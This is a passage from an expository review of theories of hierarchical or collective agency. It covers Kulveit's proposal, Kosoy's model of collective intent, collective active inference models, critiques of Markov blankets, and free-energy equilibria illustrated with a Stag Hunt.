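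Kulveit objects that traders can only interact through their bids. People in a company also advise each other, and parts of a mind may do something similar. If traders can make even a few deals outside the market, the dynamics change. He would also like to describe bad outcomes, such as people sabotaging themselves. A pure market also tends to drive out traders with little computing power, which is worrying if the traders stand for parts of a person. Filan noted that Oesterheld's scheme partly addresses this by giving every agent a regular income, so an agent that has been unlucky a million times can still bid again. The income keeps weak parts from disappearing altogether, but agents still interact only through bids.

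Commenters on the 2022 announcement also suggested looking at Jules Hedges's work on games built out of smaller games, and at organisational economics, which has a lot of game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. The commenter who recommended the economics added that economists have found few simple solutions, perhaps because the phenomena are complex. If so, a vertical theory as simple as the basic results of game theory may not exist.

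### The attraction of active inference

Active inference appealed to Kulveit because it represents an agent's goals as beliefs. If the agent's expectations about other agents are beliefs too, then a goal about another agent's goals needs no new kind of object. For example, a company might strongly expect its employees to be loyal, in the way that a cold person expects to be warm. If the employees turn out to be disloyal, the company can reduce the resulting prediction error by changing the employees.

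Kulveit also likes that, in the versions closest to neuroscience, influence runs in both directions, with predictions going down and errors coming back up. In social choice, influence runs only upward, and in a market it runs both ways but little passes in either direction.

This picture does not yet explain companies, because the layers in the brain belong to one generative model, while a company and its employees each have their own. Somebody would still have to show how the employees' beliefs combine into the company's beliefs, and how the company's beliefs act on the employees. Kulveit told Filan that he was more hopeful about mathematics based on active inference than about the alternatives, but added, "I would not claim we are there yet".

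At that time, the theory was only part of the group's work. Besides Kulveit and Gavenčiak, the group included Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Nora Ammann. They spent most of their time on a theory of how agents with limited computing power interact and on experiments with language models. Kulveit thought they were trying to do slightly too much, but he also thought it would be difficult for a group to work only on hierarchical agency and that the other projects were easier to make progress on.

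### Kosoy's model of collective intent

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, contributed one of the few pieces of mathematics in the debate in a comment on the 2024 post. She was not fully convinced that hierarchy is the right way to frame the problem, but she thought somebody should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent. A good answer might make the worry about divided minds unnecessary, if it showed that a human can be treated as a single agent.

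Her model, which she called extremely simplistic, has a set D of possible decisions, a set W of possible worlds and a set O of outcomes. A known process G takes a decision and a world and gives a probability distribution over outcomes. An observer sees the agent make a decision d* and asks whether any beliefs and goals would make sense of it. The beliefs are a function ζ that gives, for each decision d, a probability distribution over worlds. The goals are a utility function u on outcomes. The observer can ascribe ζ and u to the agent if d* is the only decision that maximises

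E[u(o)], where w is drawn from ζ(d) and o from G(d, w)

The word "only" is important because, if ties were allowed, an observer could explain any decision by saying that the agent doesn't care about anything.

Some decisions fail this test. Suppose there is only one possible world, so each decision gives a lottery over outcomes. An observer can then ascribe intent to a decision only if some utility function ranks its lottery strictly above all the others. Geometrically, the lottery has to be an exposed point of the convex hull of the available lotteries, which means a corner of the shape they span.

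Kosoy applies the test to a group by treating the group's joint decision as a single decision and everyone outside the group as part of the world. The same definition then works for one agent, any subset of agents, or all of them together.

Her example has two players, each of whom can choose heads, choose tails or flip a fair coin. The outcome is the pair of results. If both players flip, each has intent individually. The first player, for instance, might want the results to match, with utility 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. She believes that the other player will choose tails if she chooses heads, choose heads if she chooses tails, and flip if she flips. Her expected utility is then 0 for choosing heads or tails and 0.5 for flipping, so flipping is her only best decision. The second player can want a mismatch and hold the opposite beliefs. This is matching pennies, in which each player fears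 being predictable.

The two players have no collective intent when they both flip. Whatever utilities an observer gives the pair, two flips are worth the average of the four possible outcomes, which is never higher than the best of the four. The players could get that best outcome for certain by each choosing heads or tails, so two flips are never the only best decision. If both players choose a side, the pair does have collective intent, because an observer can say that it wanted exactly that result.

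In the rest of the example, the test is easier for individuals to pass than for the pair. A single player passes whatever she does, since choosing heads makes sense if she likes heads. The pair passes with only four of its nine possible joint decisions, those without a flip. Individuals pass easily because they can hold strange beliefs about the other player, while the pair has no one outside it to hold such beliefs about.

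The test also gives the wrong answer for coincidences. Two strangers who both happen to choose heads count as having collective intent, although nothing connects them. This is a serious problem for a definition of a superagent, because Kulveit distinguishes a corporation from a crowd by how the people are organised. To tell coincidence from organisation, an observer would have to see how the strangers behave when something changes, but the model covers only one decision.

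The model does well on two of the group's three conditions, since it uses the same objects at every level and those objects represent beliefs and goals. It does badly on the third because its utilities apply to outcomes and not to other agents' utilities, so it cannot easily express a company that wants loyal employees. Kosoy wrote that a full theory would need much more machinery, including infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that reason with sets of probability distributions instead of single ones.

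### Objections to the programme

Kosoy also thought that researchers should develop the theory of single agents before moving on to composite ones. This is a natural order if a superagent is just another agent, because a definition of agency that fails for one agent will also fail for a superagent such as a company. She conceded that starting from the hierarchical end might also be useful. Otherwise, a theory of single agents could contain assumptions that only work at one level, and nobody would notice until they tried to combine several agents into one.

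Another commenter asked whether the key question was still whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned. Kulveit answered that being at the "top" of his hierarchy has nothing to do with power. The Tea Appreciation Society, however weak, is above its members only because they make it up. The reply clears up a misunderstanding, but one can still ask whether it is enough to align the most powerful agents, wherever they sit in the hierarchy. Kulveit would have to answer that powerful agents are themselves composite. He did say in the same exchange that he expects the first artificial general intelligence to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is.

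The commenter disagreed with this too, and argued that subagents are a poor model of the human mind, more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter expected the first general AI systems to have components with different abilities and tendencies, but thought it wouldn't help much to call those components agents. If that is right, the programme is much less relevant to individual minds and models. It would still apply to companies and states, whose members are agents by any definition.

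The same commenter doubted that a mathematical theory was the right goal. In economics, politics and psychology, researchers use mathematics for parts of a system and combine many tools to understand the whole. The commenter suspected that the culture of AI alignment makes people rely too heavily on formal methods. Kulveit replied by comparing two ways to train a model. A developer can tell it to reduce the KL divergence, a precise measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Or the developer can write in plain English that the model should adjust itself so that what it reads is less surprising, and let an AI judge whether it has done so. The second method depends on what the judge understands by "surprising", which may drift if training goes on long enough. Kulveit thinks such instructions work today mainly because developers use far more computing power for the earlier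 stages of training.

His reply makes a good case for using equations to specify how an AI's values may change. But the commenter's point was about understanding complex systems, and it still seems right, because an equation for fair change would not by itself explain how a particular company or model works.

Some commenters criticized the demand for a scale-free theory. One warned that physicists often need different laws for small and large systems. For example, a gas has a temperature and a pressure, but a single molecule has neither. If the same is true of agents, a theory that used the same objects at every level would leave out what is special about each one. Another commenter thought that mobs, corporations and countries are somewhat less agent-like than humans, so the theory might need degrees of agency. The same commenter pointed out that groups form and dissolve all the time, whereas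 most game theory assumes a fixed set of players. Both points are compatible with Kulveit's conditions, but they make those conditions harder to meet with a simple theory.

### Work since 2024

The 2024 post ends with "To be continued", but the Prague group does not appear to have published a formalism since then that meets its three conditions. It did publish the work on games between agents with limited computing power that Kulveit had told Filan was forthcoming. In its review of technical AI safety in 2025, Arb Research named Kulveit and his group among those developing new kinds of game theory for situations with many AI systems. The project still seems to be active, as Kulveit's profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists "mathematical theories of cooperation and kindness across scales" among his current interests.

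Other researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes agents that can be split into subagents of the same type. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond give a more developed answer to the question that interested Kosoy. Like Kulveit, they count a group as an agent if treating it as one successfully predicts its behaviour, though they do not belong to the Prague group or start from active inference.

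Their method uses causal games, which are diagrams of who decides what, what each decision affects and what each agent wants. They start with a detailed game that contains all the members of a group, then ask whether a simpler game, with one agent in place of the group, summarizes it faithfully. The simpler game has to preserve the causal relations of the detailed one, so it must also correctly predict what would happen if somebody intervened.

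Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward it will bring. The critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's goal is to get a high prediction, so neither has the true reward as its goal. But if the critic's predictions are accurate for every action, an actor that follows them will choose the action with the highest true reward. Seen from outside, the system pursues reward. Earlier researchers had noticed that one could draw the system as a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues explain why this is legitimate. They also apply the method to voting and measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a collective agent.

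They deal with empty explanations differently from Kosoy. If an observer may say that a thing is indifferent to all outcomes, then anything counts as an agent, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour responds to changes elsewhere in the system. This would rule out two strangers who choose heads whatever happens. It is also closer to how people judge real organisations, since a company that did the same thing in every market would not seem to have much of a strategy.

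The framework meets two of Kulveit's conditions reasonably well, because the detailed model and the summary are both causal games and both contain agents with goals. But it is less expressive than he wants. When the actor and the critic are merged into one agent in the summary, they no longer appear there as separate agents. Kulveit wants to represent both levels at once so that he can describe what the whole is doing to its parts. A cult might easily pass the test for a collective agent, but the result would not show whether its members had lost anything by joining.

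## Collectives modelled as single active inference agents

Active inference researchers had their own account of agents made of agents before the Prague group published its conditions for a theory. It begins with nested Markov blankets, such as those of cells within a body. They argue that if a group of people also maintains a Markov blanket, the group is itself an active inference agent. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, describe the result as free energy minimisation on two scales at once, with the whole and each part minimising their own free energy.

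If this is right, the whole and its parts are automatically the same type of object, which is Kulveit's first requirement for a theory. But in early simulations, the programmer mostly specified the group in advance. In some models of how a body forms, for example, the programmer gives every cell a prior expectation about its place in the finished structure, and the structure forms as the cells act to fulfil these expectations. Kaufmann and colleagues object that the collective behaviour in such models comes from the designer, and they wanted it to arise from what the agents do.

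### Three conditions for a collective agent

The engineering paper *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) sets out when the general claim should hold, using the example of a team of football-playing robots. Some of a player's contacts with the world face outward, such as the camera that follows the ball and the leg that kicks it, while others face inward, toward teammates, such as the gesture that calls for a pass. The players' outward-facing contacts together form the team's blanket. The players' beliefs and their signals to each other are internal to the team.

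The first requirement is a collective blanket. Players' internal states may influence each other only through the players' senses and actions, for instance when one player gestures and another sees it. According to de Vries, this sparse pattern of influence ensures that the team's outward-facing contacts screen off its inside from the ball and the opponents. Without that, no boundary would separate the team from its environment.

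De Vries also requires a separation of timescales, meaning each player's own inference must run faster than the players' influence on each other. The fast fluctuations then average out, and a few slowly changing variables are enough to describe the team as a whole, instead of player by player.

Finally, the team needs a collective steady state, a stable long-run distribution in which some configurations are typical and others rare. The equations then describe the team as tending to return to its typical configurations, which can be read as minimising its surprise. De Vries says that for single agents, the further step of treating internal states as beliefs is "not forced by the dynamics themselves", and the same must apply to a team.

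These are demanding conditions, and de Vries calls the football team a schematic application that he has not formally derived. Players react to a shout about as quickly as they change their minds about anything else, so the timescales may not separate. A team also plays differently after conceding a goal, which makes a steady state doubtful. Even if there is one, active inference identifies an agent's preferred states with the ones it typically occupies. Taken literally, this has the strange implication that a team that usually loses prefers to lose.

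### Two foragers and a group that does not act

Kaufmann and colleagues simulated two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent has to infer its position from a chemical sensor that reads "yes" more often in some parts of the ring than in others. One agent's sensor is very good and the other's is very poor. Each agent tries to reach either of two targets, one shared and one private.

The researchers then varied two abilities. Theory of mind lets the weak agent learn from its partner's movements. If the partner stops, it has probably reached one of its targets. The weak agent can see how far away the partner is, so it can then infer its own position too. Goal alignment removes the private targets. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 180 times.

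With theory of mind alone, the weak agent found its targets faster, but the group's performance did not appear to improve. With goal alignment alone, the group did better, but the weak agent did worse than it had with theory of mind. With both, the weak agent and the group clearly improved.

To measure the group's performance, Kaufmann and colleagues imagined many copies of the pair and treated all the agents' positions together as the group's belief. The group's model assigns high probability to the agents having reached the food, so its free energy falls as they get there. Goal alignment therefore improves the group's performance almost automatically, because agents without private targets have no other target. The result for theory of mind is more informative. Theory of mind made the weak agent more competent, but the agent still went to its private target about half the time, so the group's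 performance did not improve.

The paper describes the group's intelligence as emerging without outside incentives, though the researchers assigned the shared target. Because they also left the group's actions undefined and studied a single step of inference at the group level, the model shows how a group could perceive something together but not much about how it could act.

### What it means for a group of spins to infer

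*Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins, Klein and colleagues, 2022) presents a case in which the group's model can be calculated exactly. The paper starts from the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets and which consists of many spins that point up (+1) or down (−1) and tend to line up with their neighbours. It then turns each spin into an active inference agent.

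An agent sees its neighbours' spins and assumes that they all reflect one hidden state, which is also up or down. A voter might guess the mood of her town in the same way from the signs in her neighbours' windows. If S is the number of neighbours pointing up minus the number pointing down, Bayes' rule gives the agent's belief that the hidden state is up:

P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γS)))

The constant γ measures how much the agent trusts its neighbours as evidence, and ζ is its initial leaning. If γ is 0.5 and the agent has no initial leaning, then with three neighbours up and one down (S = 2), it assigns an 88 percent probability to the hidden state being up.

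The agent then acts by choosing its own spin at random according to this belief, so it points up with 88 percent probability. Its neighbours see the new spin and update in turn.

This rule is identical to Glauber dynamics, a standard method for simulating magnets, so its long-run behaviour is already known. If the agents take turns, the group visits each pattern of spins with a probability proportional to exp(−E), where

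E = −γ Σ σᵢσⱼ − ζ Σ σᵢ

Here σᵢ is the spin of agent i, and the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. Patterns in which neighbours agree have low energy E, so they occur often.

A small example shows the role of inference. Three agents, A, B and C, stand in a row, so B neighbours both A and C. Somebody holds A permanently in the up state, while B and C keep updating with γ = 0.5 and no initial leaning. Over a long period, B and C divide their time as follows.

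| B | C | exp(−E) | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 2.72 | 53% |
| up | down | 1.00 | 20% |
| down | up | 0.37 | 7% |
| down | down | 1.00 | 20% |

The three agents can be compared to pixels in a damaged black-and-white photograph, where neighbouring pixels usually match and only A has survived. Working out the missing pixels with Bayes' rule gives exactly the probabilities in the last column. C, for example, is up about 61 percent of the time, which is the right degree of confidence given A, even though C never sees A. The group infers the missing pixels in the sense that its patterns occur with the frequencies given by Bayes' rule. The model behind these probabilities, a kind of neural network called a Boltzmann machine, describes the whole row, and no single agent has it.

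The match is exact, but it depends on three conditions. Any two neighbours must trust each other equally, so the match fails if an employee takes her manager's opinion more seriously than he takes hers. Each agent must attribute everything it sees to one hidden state. The agents must also update one at a time. Two neighbours who take turns, again with γ = 0.5, agree 73 percent of the time, as the formula predicts. If they update simultaneously, each responds to what the other was doing a moment ago, and they agree only half the time.

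Even when everything works, the group only perceives, and Heins and colleagues write that "the higher level is not an active inference agent". They treat their result as evidence against the view that such systems are agents at every level. Their one exact case shows that a collection of active inference agents can carry out inference together without forming another active inference agent, but it cannot refute that view for groups that meet de Vries's conditions.

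### Recovering a group's model from its choices

For most groups, nobody can derive the group's model with a formula. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating the group like a subject in a psychology experiment and estimating its hidden model from what it sees and does.

Their group plays a slot machine with three arms. One arm pays out with 80 percent probability and each of the others with 20 percent. A sensory member reports the last outcome to the rest. Between 4 and 100 internal members, each an active inference agent, then vote for an arm, and an active member pulls one. In the basic version, the active member picks each arm with probability proportional to its votes. The researchers recorded only the group's outcomes and pulls, and fitted a single-player model to them. They estimated one parameter, action precision, which measures how reliably a player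 chooses the option it considers best.

When all the internal members had the same precision, the group had that precision too. When they differed, the group's precision was close to their average but rose more slowly than the average. One would expect both results from a group that copies its members' votes in proportion.

Changing the voting rule had a much larger effect. When the active member always followed the most popular vote, the group became far more precise than its members, especially if it was large. For instance, suppose each of 100 members votes for the best of three arms with 60 percent probability and for each of the other two with 20 percent. The group then picks the best arm 60 percent of the time under proportional voting, and almost every time under the new rule. The group's behaviour thus depended on its voting rule as well as its members, which fits Kulveit's hunch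 that organisation is what separates a corporation from a crowd.

In the last experiment, the members wanted different outcomes, and the group's estimated precision dropped sharply. Suppose half the members want a payout and always vote for the good arm, while the other half want to avoid a payout and split their votes evenly between the other two arms. The group will pull the good arm half the time. A single player who wanted payouts but chose carelessly could do the same. An observer who fits a single-player model to the group will therefore interpret the disagreement as noise in one agent's choices, even though each member has clear preferences.

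Unlike the groups in the earlier models, this one both observes and acts. The researchers built its blanket into the experiment by deciding which members could see the outcomes and which could pull the arms. They also gave the members accurate knowledge of the odds, so the group had nothing to learn. They say their method should also work for blankets that form on their own, provided somebody can identify the group's observations and actions. Identifying these may take most of the effort when applying the method to a real organisation.

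### A school of fish that senses darkness

Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dark water. A single shiner cannot tell in which direction the water gets darker, but a school can follow a moving patch of shade. In an established model of this behaviour, each fish slows down in the dark, stays close to its neighbours and swims in roughly the same direction as they do. When the fish on the darker side of the school slow down, the others turn towards them, and so the school turns towards the shade.

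Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, asked whether one can also describe the school as inferring the direction of the shade. The individual fish in his simulation have no beliefs, so any inference has to belong to the school. The evidence comes from differences in speed between fish. If one fish is east of another and swims more slowly, the water is probably darker to the east. Comparing these two fish gives no information about north and south, but comparing them with a third fish to the north can. Heins combined many such comparisons into a probability distribution over the direction and steepness of the change in darkness, and treated this distribution as the school's belief.

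Heins tested the idea on simulated schools of 4 to 256 fish. In schools of 64, the inferred direction was typically within about 15 degrees of the true direction at the centre of the school. In schools of 256, the error was closer to 60 degrees, partly because the direction varies across the water that such a large school covers. When he shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, the estimate lost almost all its accuracy, so it depended on which fish were swimming slowly.

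The belief was often too confident. With 128 fish, the squared errors were about three times as large as the stated uncertainty implied. Heins says it would count against his account if the uncertainty failed to track the errors, so the large schools are a problem for it by his own standard.

The belief's accuracy also doesn't show that the school uses it. An outside statistician could calculate the direction of the shade from the speeds of the fish even if the school neither inferred nor used it. Heins therefore used the belief, together with the school's previous direction, to predict where the school would swim next. The predictions beat a shuffled baseline, most clearly for small schools. They also accounted for about 90 percent of the differences between group sizes in how well schools stayed in the dark, though he checked this on runs that had also helped him choose the model.

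Under certain assumptions, the school's turn towards the shade has the same form as an action that minimises expected free energy. Heins has not checked whether the school meets those assumptions. The decisive test would be to identify a physical property of the school that stores its belief, disturb that property, and see whether it changes as Bayesian updating requires. Heins describes this test but has not done it. Still, he specifies what the group believes, what the belief is about and what would prove his description wrong, which most people who discuss intelligent swarms do not.

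### What a blanket proves

The general claim identifies agents by their Markov blankets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the concept to find which variables matter for inferring another variable. In a doctor's model, for example, the blanket of a disease consists of its causes, its symptoms and the other possible causes of those symptoms. Once the doctor knows these, nothing else in the model can tell her more about whether the patient has the disease, but they don't form a physical boundary around it.

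*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind a Pearl blanket and distinguishes it from a Friston blanket, which writers on the free energy principle treat as a real boundary between an agent and its world. Pearl blankets have empirical support but are of little philosophical use, while Friston blankets could be more useful but need strong theoretical assumptions. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, writes in a short summary with the same title that conclusions about what really exists require extra metaphysical premises.

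Ramstead (*The empire strikes back*, 2021) disputed the distinction by appealing to instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools for prediction and need not mirror reality. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, 2022) found the distinction helpful but saw a continuum between its two ends. Instrumentalism is a reasonable defence of drawing a blanket around a company, but it makes the company's agency depend on whether modelling it as an agent predicts successfully, as in Kulveit's test.

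Researchers also disagree about whether blankets exist where the theory needs them. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed that different papers use non-equivalent definitions of the blanket, and gave a counterexample to a central result of the original theory. They did not think these problems ruled out the general idea.

De Vries's argument for a collective blanket infers statistical separation from sparse influence, a step that critics have attacked. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the intuition behind this step to networks without loops, where one can read a blanket directly off the connections. Agents and their environments, however, influence each other in loops. For example, if two colleagues communicate only through notes left on a desk, knowing today's note does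 not make their beliefs independent, because both may remember yesterday's. Their beliefs would be independent only given the complete series of notes.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that sparse influence does not generally produce a blanket in the steady state, and they define blankets on whole histories instead. Under this definition a collective can still have a blanket, but an observer has to know everything that has crossed the boundary over time, not just the boundary's present state.

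Another reply is that blankets are common. Raja and colleagues had argued that the free energy principle applies only to systems with blankets, and that some interesting systems, such as candle flames, have none. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds that essentially all systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense" as the number of variables grows, and it allows for soft blankets, which separate a system from its surroundings only approximately. This may preserve the principle's generality, but if essentially every large system has a blanket, having one does not distinguish a corporation from a crowd.

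Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested for Markov blankets in simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete for a nutrient and die. The spots look so much like simple organisms that one would expect them to have blankets if anything does. Pearson measured how much the inside of a spot reveals about its surroundings, with zero meaning nothing. The value was 0.075. Taking account of the chemicals flowing across the boundary should have lowered the value, but it rose to 0.130. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so anyone who knows the flow and one side can infer something about the other. Taking account of the concentrations at the boundary lowered the value only to 0.061.

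Pearson did find a working blanket in a band of the surrounding liquid about as thick as a spot's radius. But an even thinner band was enough around empty discs of the same size. The separation came from how chemicals diffuse and did not require a spot. He could also calculate a variational free energy for the spots that rose before each division and dropped afterwards, although nothing in the chemical equations represents a belief. His results cover one model at single moments, with inside and outside each reduced to an average, so they do not rule out a thin blanket under some other description. But they show that a blanket and a well-behaved free energy can both be present where there is no reason to see an agent.

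Methods for finding blankets in data have the same limit. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm tracks how the parts of a system move and labels each one as inside an object, on its boundary or in its environment. The labels can change, so a flame can keep its boundary while new matter passes through it. This could help with groups such as companies, where staff come and go and researchers would otherwise have to define the boundary themselves. In tests, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a simulated cell, but also those of a burning fuse and a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging steel balls. Beck and Ramstead say that a blanket indicates a possible way to divide a system in two "and nothing else".

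To look for evidence that a group is an agent, one could fit two models to its behaviour, one with beliefs and preferences and one without, and see which better predicts what the group does in new circumstances. Waade and colleagues' method could provide the model with beliefs and preferences, but their experiments assumed that the group was an agent.

### Conflict between a group and its members

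Kulveit's examples of cults and corporations are interesting because the whole and its parts can want different things. These models include little such conflict. The fish have no preferences that could conflict with the school's. In de Vries's account, the team's preferences come from its typical behaviour, and he does not discuss what happens if the players dislike them.

In the Ising model, no agent can gain at the group's expense. An agent is more likely to choose the spin that lowers the energy of its own links, and because neighbours trust each other equally, that spin lowers the energy of the whole group by the same amount. Agents can still frustrate each other. If the trust between three agents is negative, so that each tends to point the opposite way from the other two, at least one pair must point the same way. Unlike in the Ising model, every player in other games can minimise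 its own free energy without minimising the group's.

The foraging model comes closer to representing conflict within a group, because a private target can draw an agent away from the one that serves the group. But the group cannot respond. The researchers remove the conflict by deleting the private targets, and the model does not distinguish between agents agreeing to this and someone imposing it on them. In Waade and colleagues' voting experiment, members can be outvoted and so dislike what the group does, but the single-agent model fitted to the group does not represent their objections. The researchers suggest adding sensory members that distort information, or members that care whether others reach their goals. Either would make the group's internal politics more realistic.

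Unlike Kulveit's corporation, none of these groups has a preference about its members' preferences. The voting group, for example, cannot try to make a dissenting member more loyal, because it can only pull one of three arms.

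## Free-energy equilibria and games between bounded agents

Conflict between members of a group is easier to describe in game theory, which gives every player its own preferences, but standard game theory assumes that players always find their best strategy. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak et al., 2024) proposes a theory of games whose players reason imperfectly, in the style of active inference.

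Its authors came from several fields. Gavenčiak and Kulveit belonged to the Prague group, while Lancelot Da Costa and Conor Heins worked on active inference. David Hyland was a doctoral student at Oxford, supervised by two of his co-authors, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Julian Gutierrez. Vojtěch Kovařík was also an author. Hyland's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sets out the definitions and proofs.

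### What each agent minimises

An agent in this theory has two probabilistic models of the future. Its world model predicts what will happen if it follows a given policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each series of observations. Its biased model is a preference prior over whole futures. The agent looks for a policy that brings its predictions close to its preferences without departing too far from its habits.

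Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues (2024), in *Path Divergence Objective*, introduced this idea for a single agent. The agent minimises

G(π) = Σₕ Q(h; π) [ln Q(h; π) − ln P(h)] − Σₕ Q(h; π) ln Q(h; π₀)

Here h is a complete history of the game, with every state, observation and action, and the sums run over all possible histories. The policy under consideration is π, and π₀ is the agent's habit, the policy it would follow without deliberation. The world model assigns a history probability Q(h; π) under policy π, and the biased model assigns it probability P(h). The first sum is the KL divergence between what the agent expects and what it wants. The second part penalizes histories that would be unlikely under the agent's habit.

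As in Da Costa and colleagues' conversion of rewards into preferences, P(h) is proportional to exp(βU(h)), where U is the agent's utility function. With this substitution, minimising G is the same as maximising

E[U(h)] − D/β

where D is the KL divergence between the histories the agent expects under its new policy and those it would expect under its habit. The constant β measures rationality. When β is close to 0, any change of habit costs too much to be worthwhile. As β grows, the cost disappears and the agent approaches an expected utility maximiser.

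The second formula also shows how much this agent differs from the usual active inference agent. If the utility function is fixed and only the policy can change, an agent that minimises G does not value information for its own sake, because the parts of the world model that would produce such a preference cancel out. Hyland derives a separate term for information gain only by assuming that the biased model takes its probabilities for hidden states from the world model, which amounts to giving the agent a preference for being well informed.

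His experiment with a T-shaped maze fits this reading. The reward was 1, the loss was 4, and seeing the cue brought a deduction. An agent that maximises only its average reward should accept a deduction of up to 1 to see the cue. A more far-sighted version of the expected free energy agent still chose to see it when the deduction was between 1 and 1.5, and so lost more than it could win. The agents that minimised G came closer to the best possible behaviour as β increased.

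### The definition of the equilibrium

In a game with several players, each has its own utilities, habits, world model and β. A set of policies, one for each player, is a free-energy equilibrium if no player can lower its own G by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Gᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all players except i. A Nash equilibrium has the same structure, but its players maximise expected utility. Hyland also defines a version for players who coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do with a traffic light. In this version, each player must decide before seeing the signal whether to follow it.

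He proves that as every player's β goes to infinity, any limit of the equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. With a shared signal, the limit is a coarse correlated equilibrium, the corresponding concept for fully rational players. He does not prove the converse, so some Nash equilibria may have no free-energy equilibria near them.

The equilibrium has a simple form in a game where everyone acts once and at the same time. Each player chooses action a with probability

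πᵢ(a) ∝ πᵢ⁰(a) exp(βᵢ uᵢ(a))

where πᵢ⁰(a) is the habitual probability of the action and uᵢ(a) is its average payoff given what the others do. Apart from habit, this is the logit version of quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who choose better options more often but not always. Game theorists still work on this concept. Zhao, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, extended it to players who differ in how they depart from perfect rationality. The new theory therefore adds little to one-shot games. Its contribution is to games with several steps, in which players cannot see everything and need a model of the world.

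Hyland shows that every one-shot game has a free-energy equilibrium but leaves the question open for longer games with hidden states, partly because he regards the space of policies as infinite-dimensional. This seems too cautious, because he assumes a finite number of states, actions, observations and time steps. A policy is therefore a finite table of probabilities, and the argument for one-shot games should carry over.

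The theory also allows players to be wrong about the world, since each judges policies by its own world model. But the proofs about Nash equilibria assume that all players know the rules, everyone's payoffs and each other's policies, and that their world models stay fixed, so nobody learns during the game.

### A Stag Hunt at two levels of rationality

The Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust, shows how these equilibria move. Two hunters each choose stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. If both hunt stag, each gets 4 points. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts hare always gets 3 points. For perfectly rational players, the game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with 75 percent probability.

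Suppose the hunters have the same β and no habit in either direction. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability p, then stag is worth 4p on average and hare is worth 3. In equilibrium, both hunters choose stag with the same probability, which has to satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(4p − 3)))

If β is 1, an option worth one more point is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If β is 5, it is about 150 times as likely. The equation has one solution in the first case and three in the second.

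| Rationality β | Probability of hunting stag | Average payoff per hunter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2.84 |
| 5 | almost 0 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 3.26 |
| 5 | 99% | 3.96 |

The less rational hunters cannot cooperate because each hunter's mistakes give the other a good reason to play safe and hunt hare. Even if each starts out certain that the other will hunt stag, which makes stag worth one point more than hare, a hunter with β at 1 chooses stag only 73 percent of the time. A partner who hunts stag 73 percent of the time isn't quite reliable enough to make stag the better choice, so each hunter's probability of choosing it falls to 48 percent. It then falls to 25, 12 and 7 percent, and settles at about 6.

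More rational hunters make so few mistakes that trust can last. With β at 5, a hunter who is certain that her partner will hunt stag does so herself more than 99 percent of the time. The equilibrium at 83 percent is a tipping point. If each hunter expects the other to hunt stag with a higher probability than that, they move towards hunting stag, and if they expect a lower one, they end up hunting hares.

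### Smarter players and different outcomes

Kulveit asked in 2018 about the effect of smarter subagents. In the Stag Hunt, the outcome can change even when all the hunters become more rational by the same amount. Once their rationality, β, passes about 3.6, a new equilibrium appears in which they nearly always cooperate.

But the hunters may not reach it. If β rises gradually from 1 to 5, their old equilibrium moves smoothly from 6 percent to almost 0. Cooperation disappears, though the hunters become slightly better off because they waste less time on hopeless stag hunts. To benefit from the new equilibrium, they would have to start trusting each other for some other reason. This supports Kulveit's worry about schemes that make a mind smarter in small steps, since the result can depend on where the mind starts as well as how smart it becomes.

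Unequal gains in rationality are worse for the hunters. If one has a β of 1 and the other a β of 5, the only equilibrium is for both to hunt hares. The less rational hunter never hunts stag more than 73 percent of the time, even when she is certain her partner will. A perfectly rational partner would hunt stag only if she did so at least 75 percent of the time, so making only the partner more rational cannot bring about cooperation.

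This theory covers only part of Kulveit's question. In his chess example, stronger players find sequences of moves that weaker ones miss. G includes a penalty for moving away from the agent's habits, but none for the search that finds the new policy. The running time of Hyland's algorithm for finding that policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An agent can therefore count as boundedly rational in this theory while doing an enormous amount of computation.

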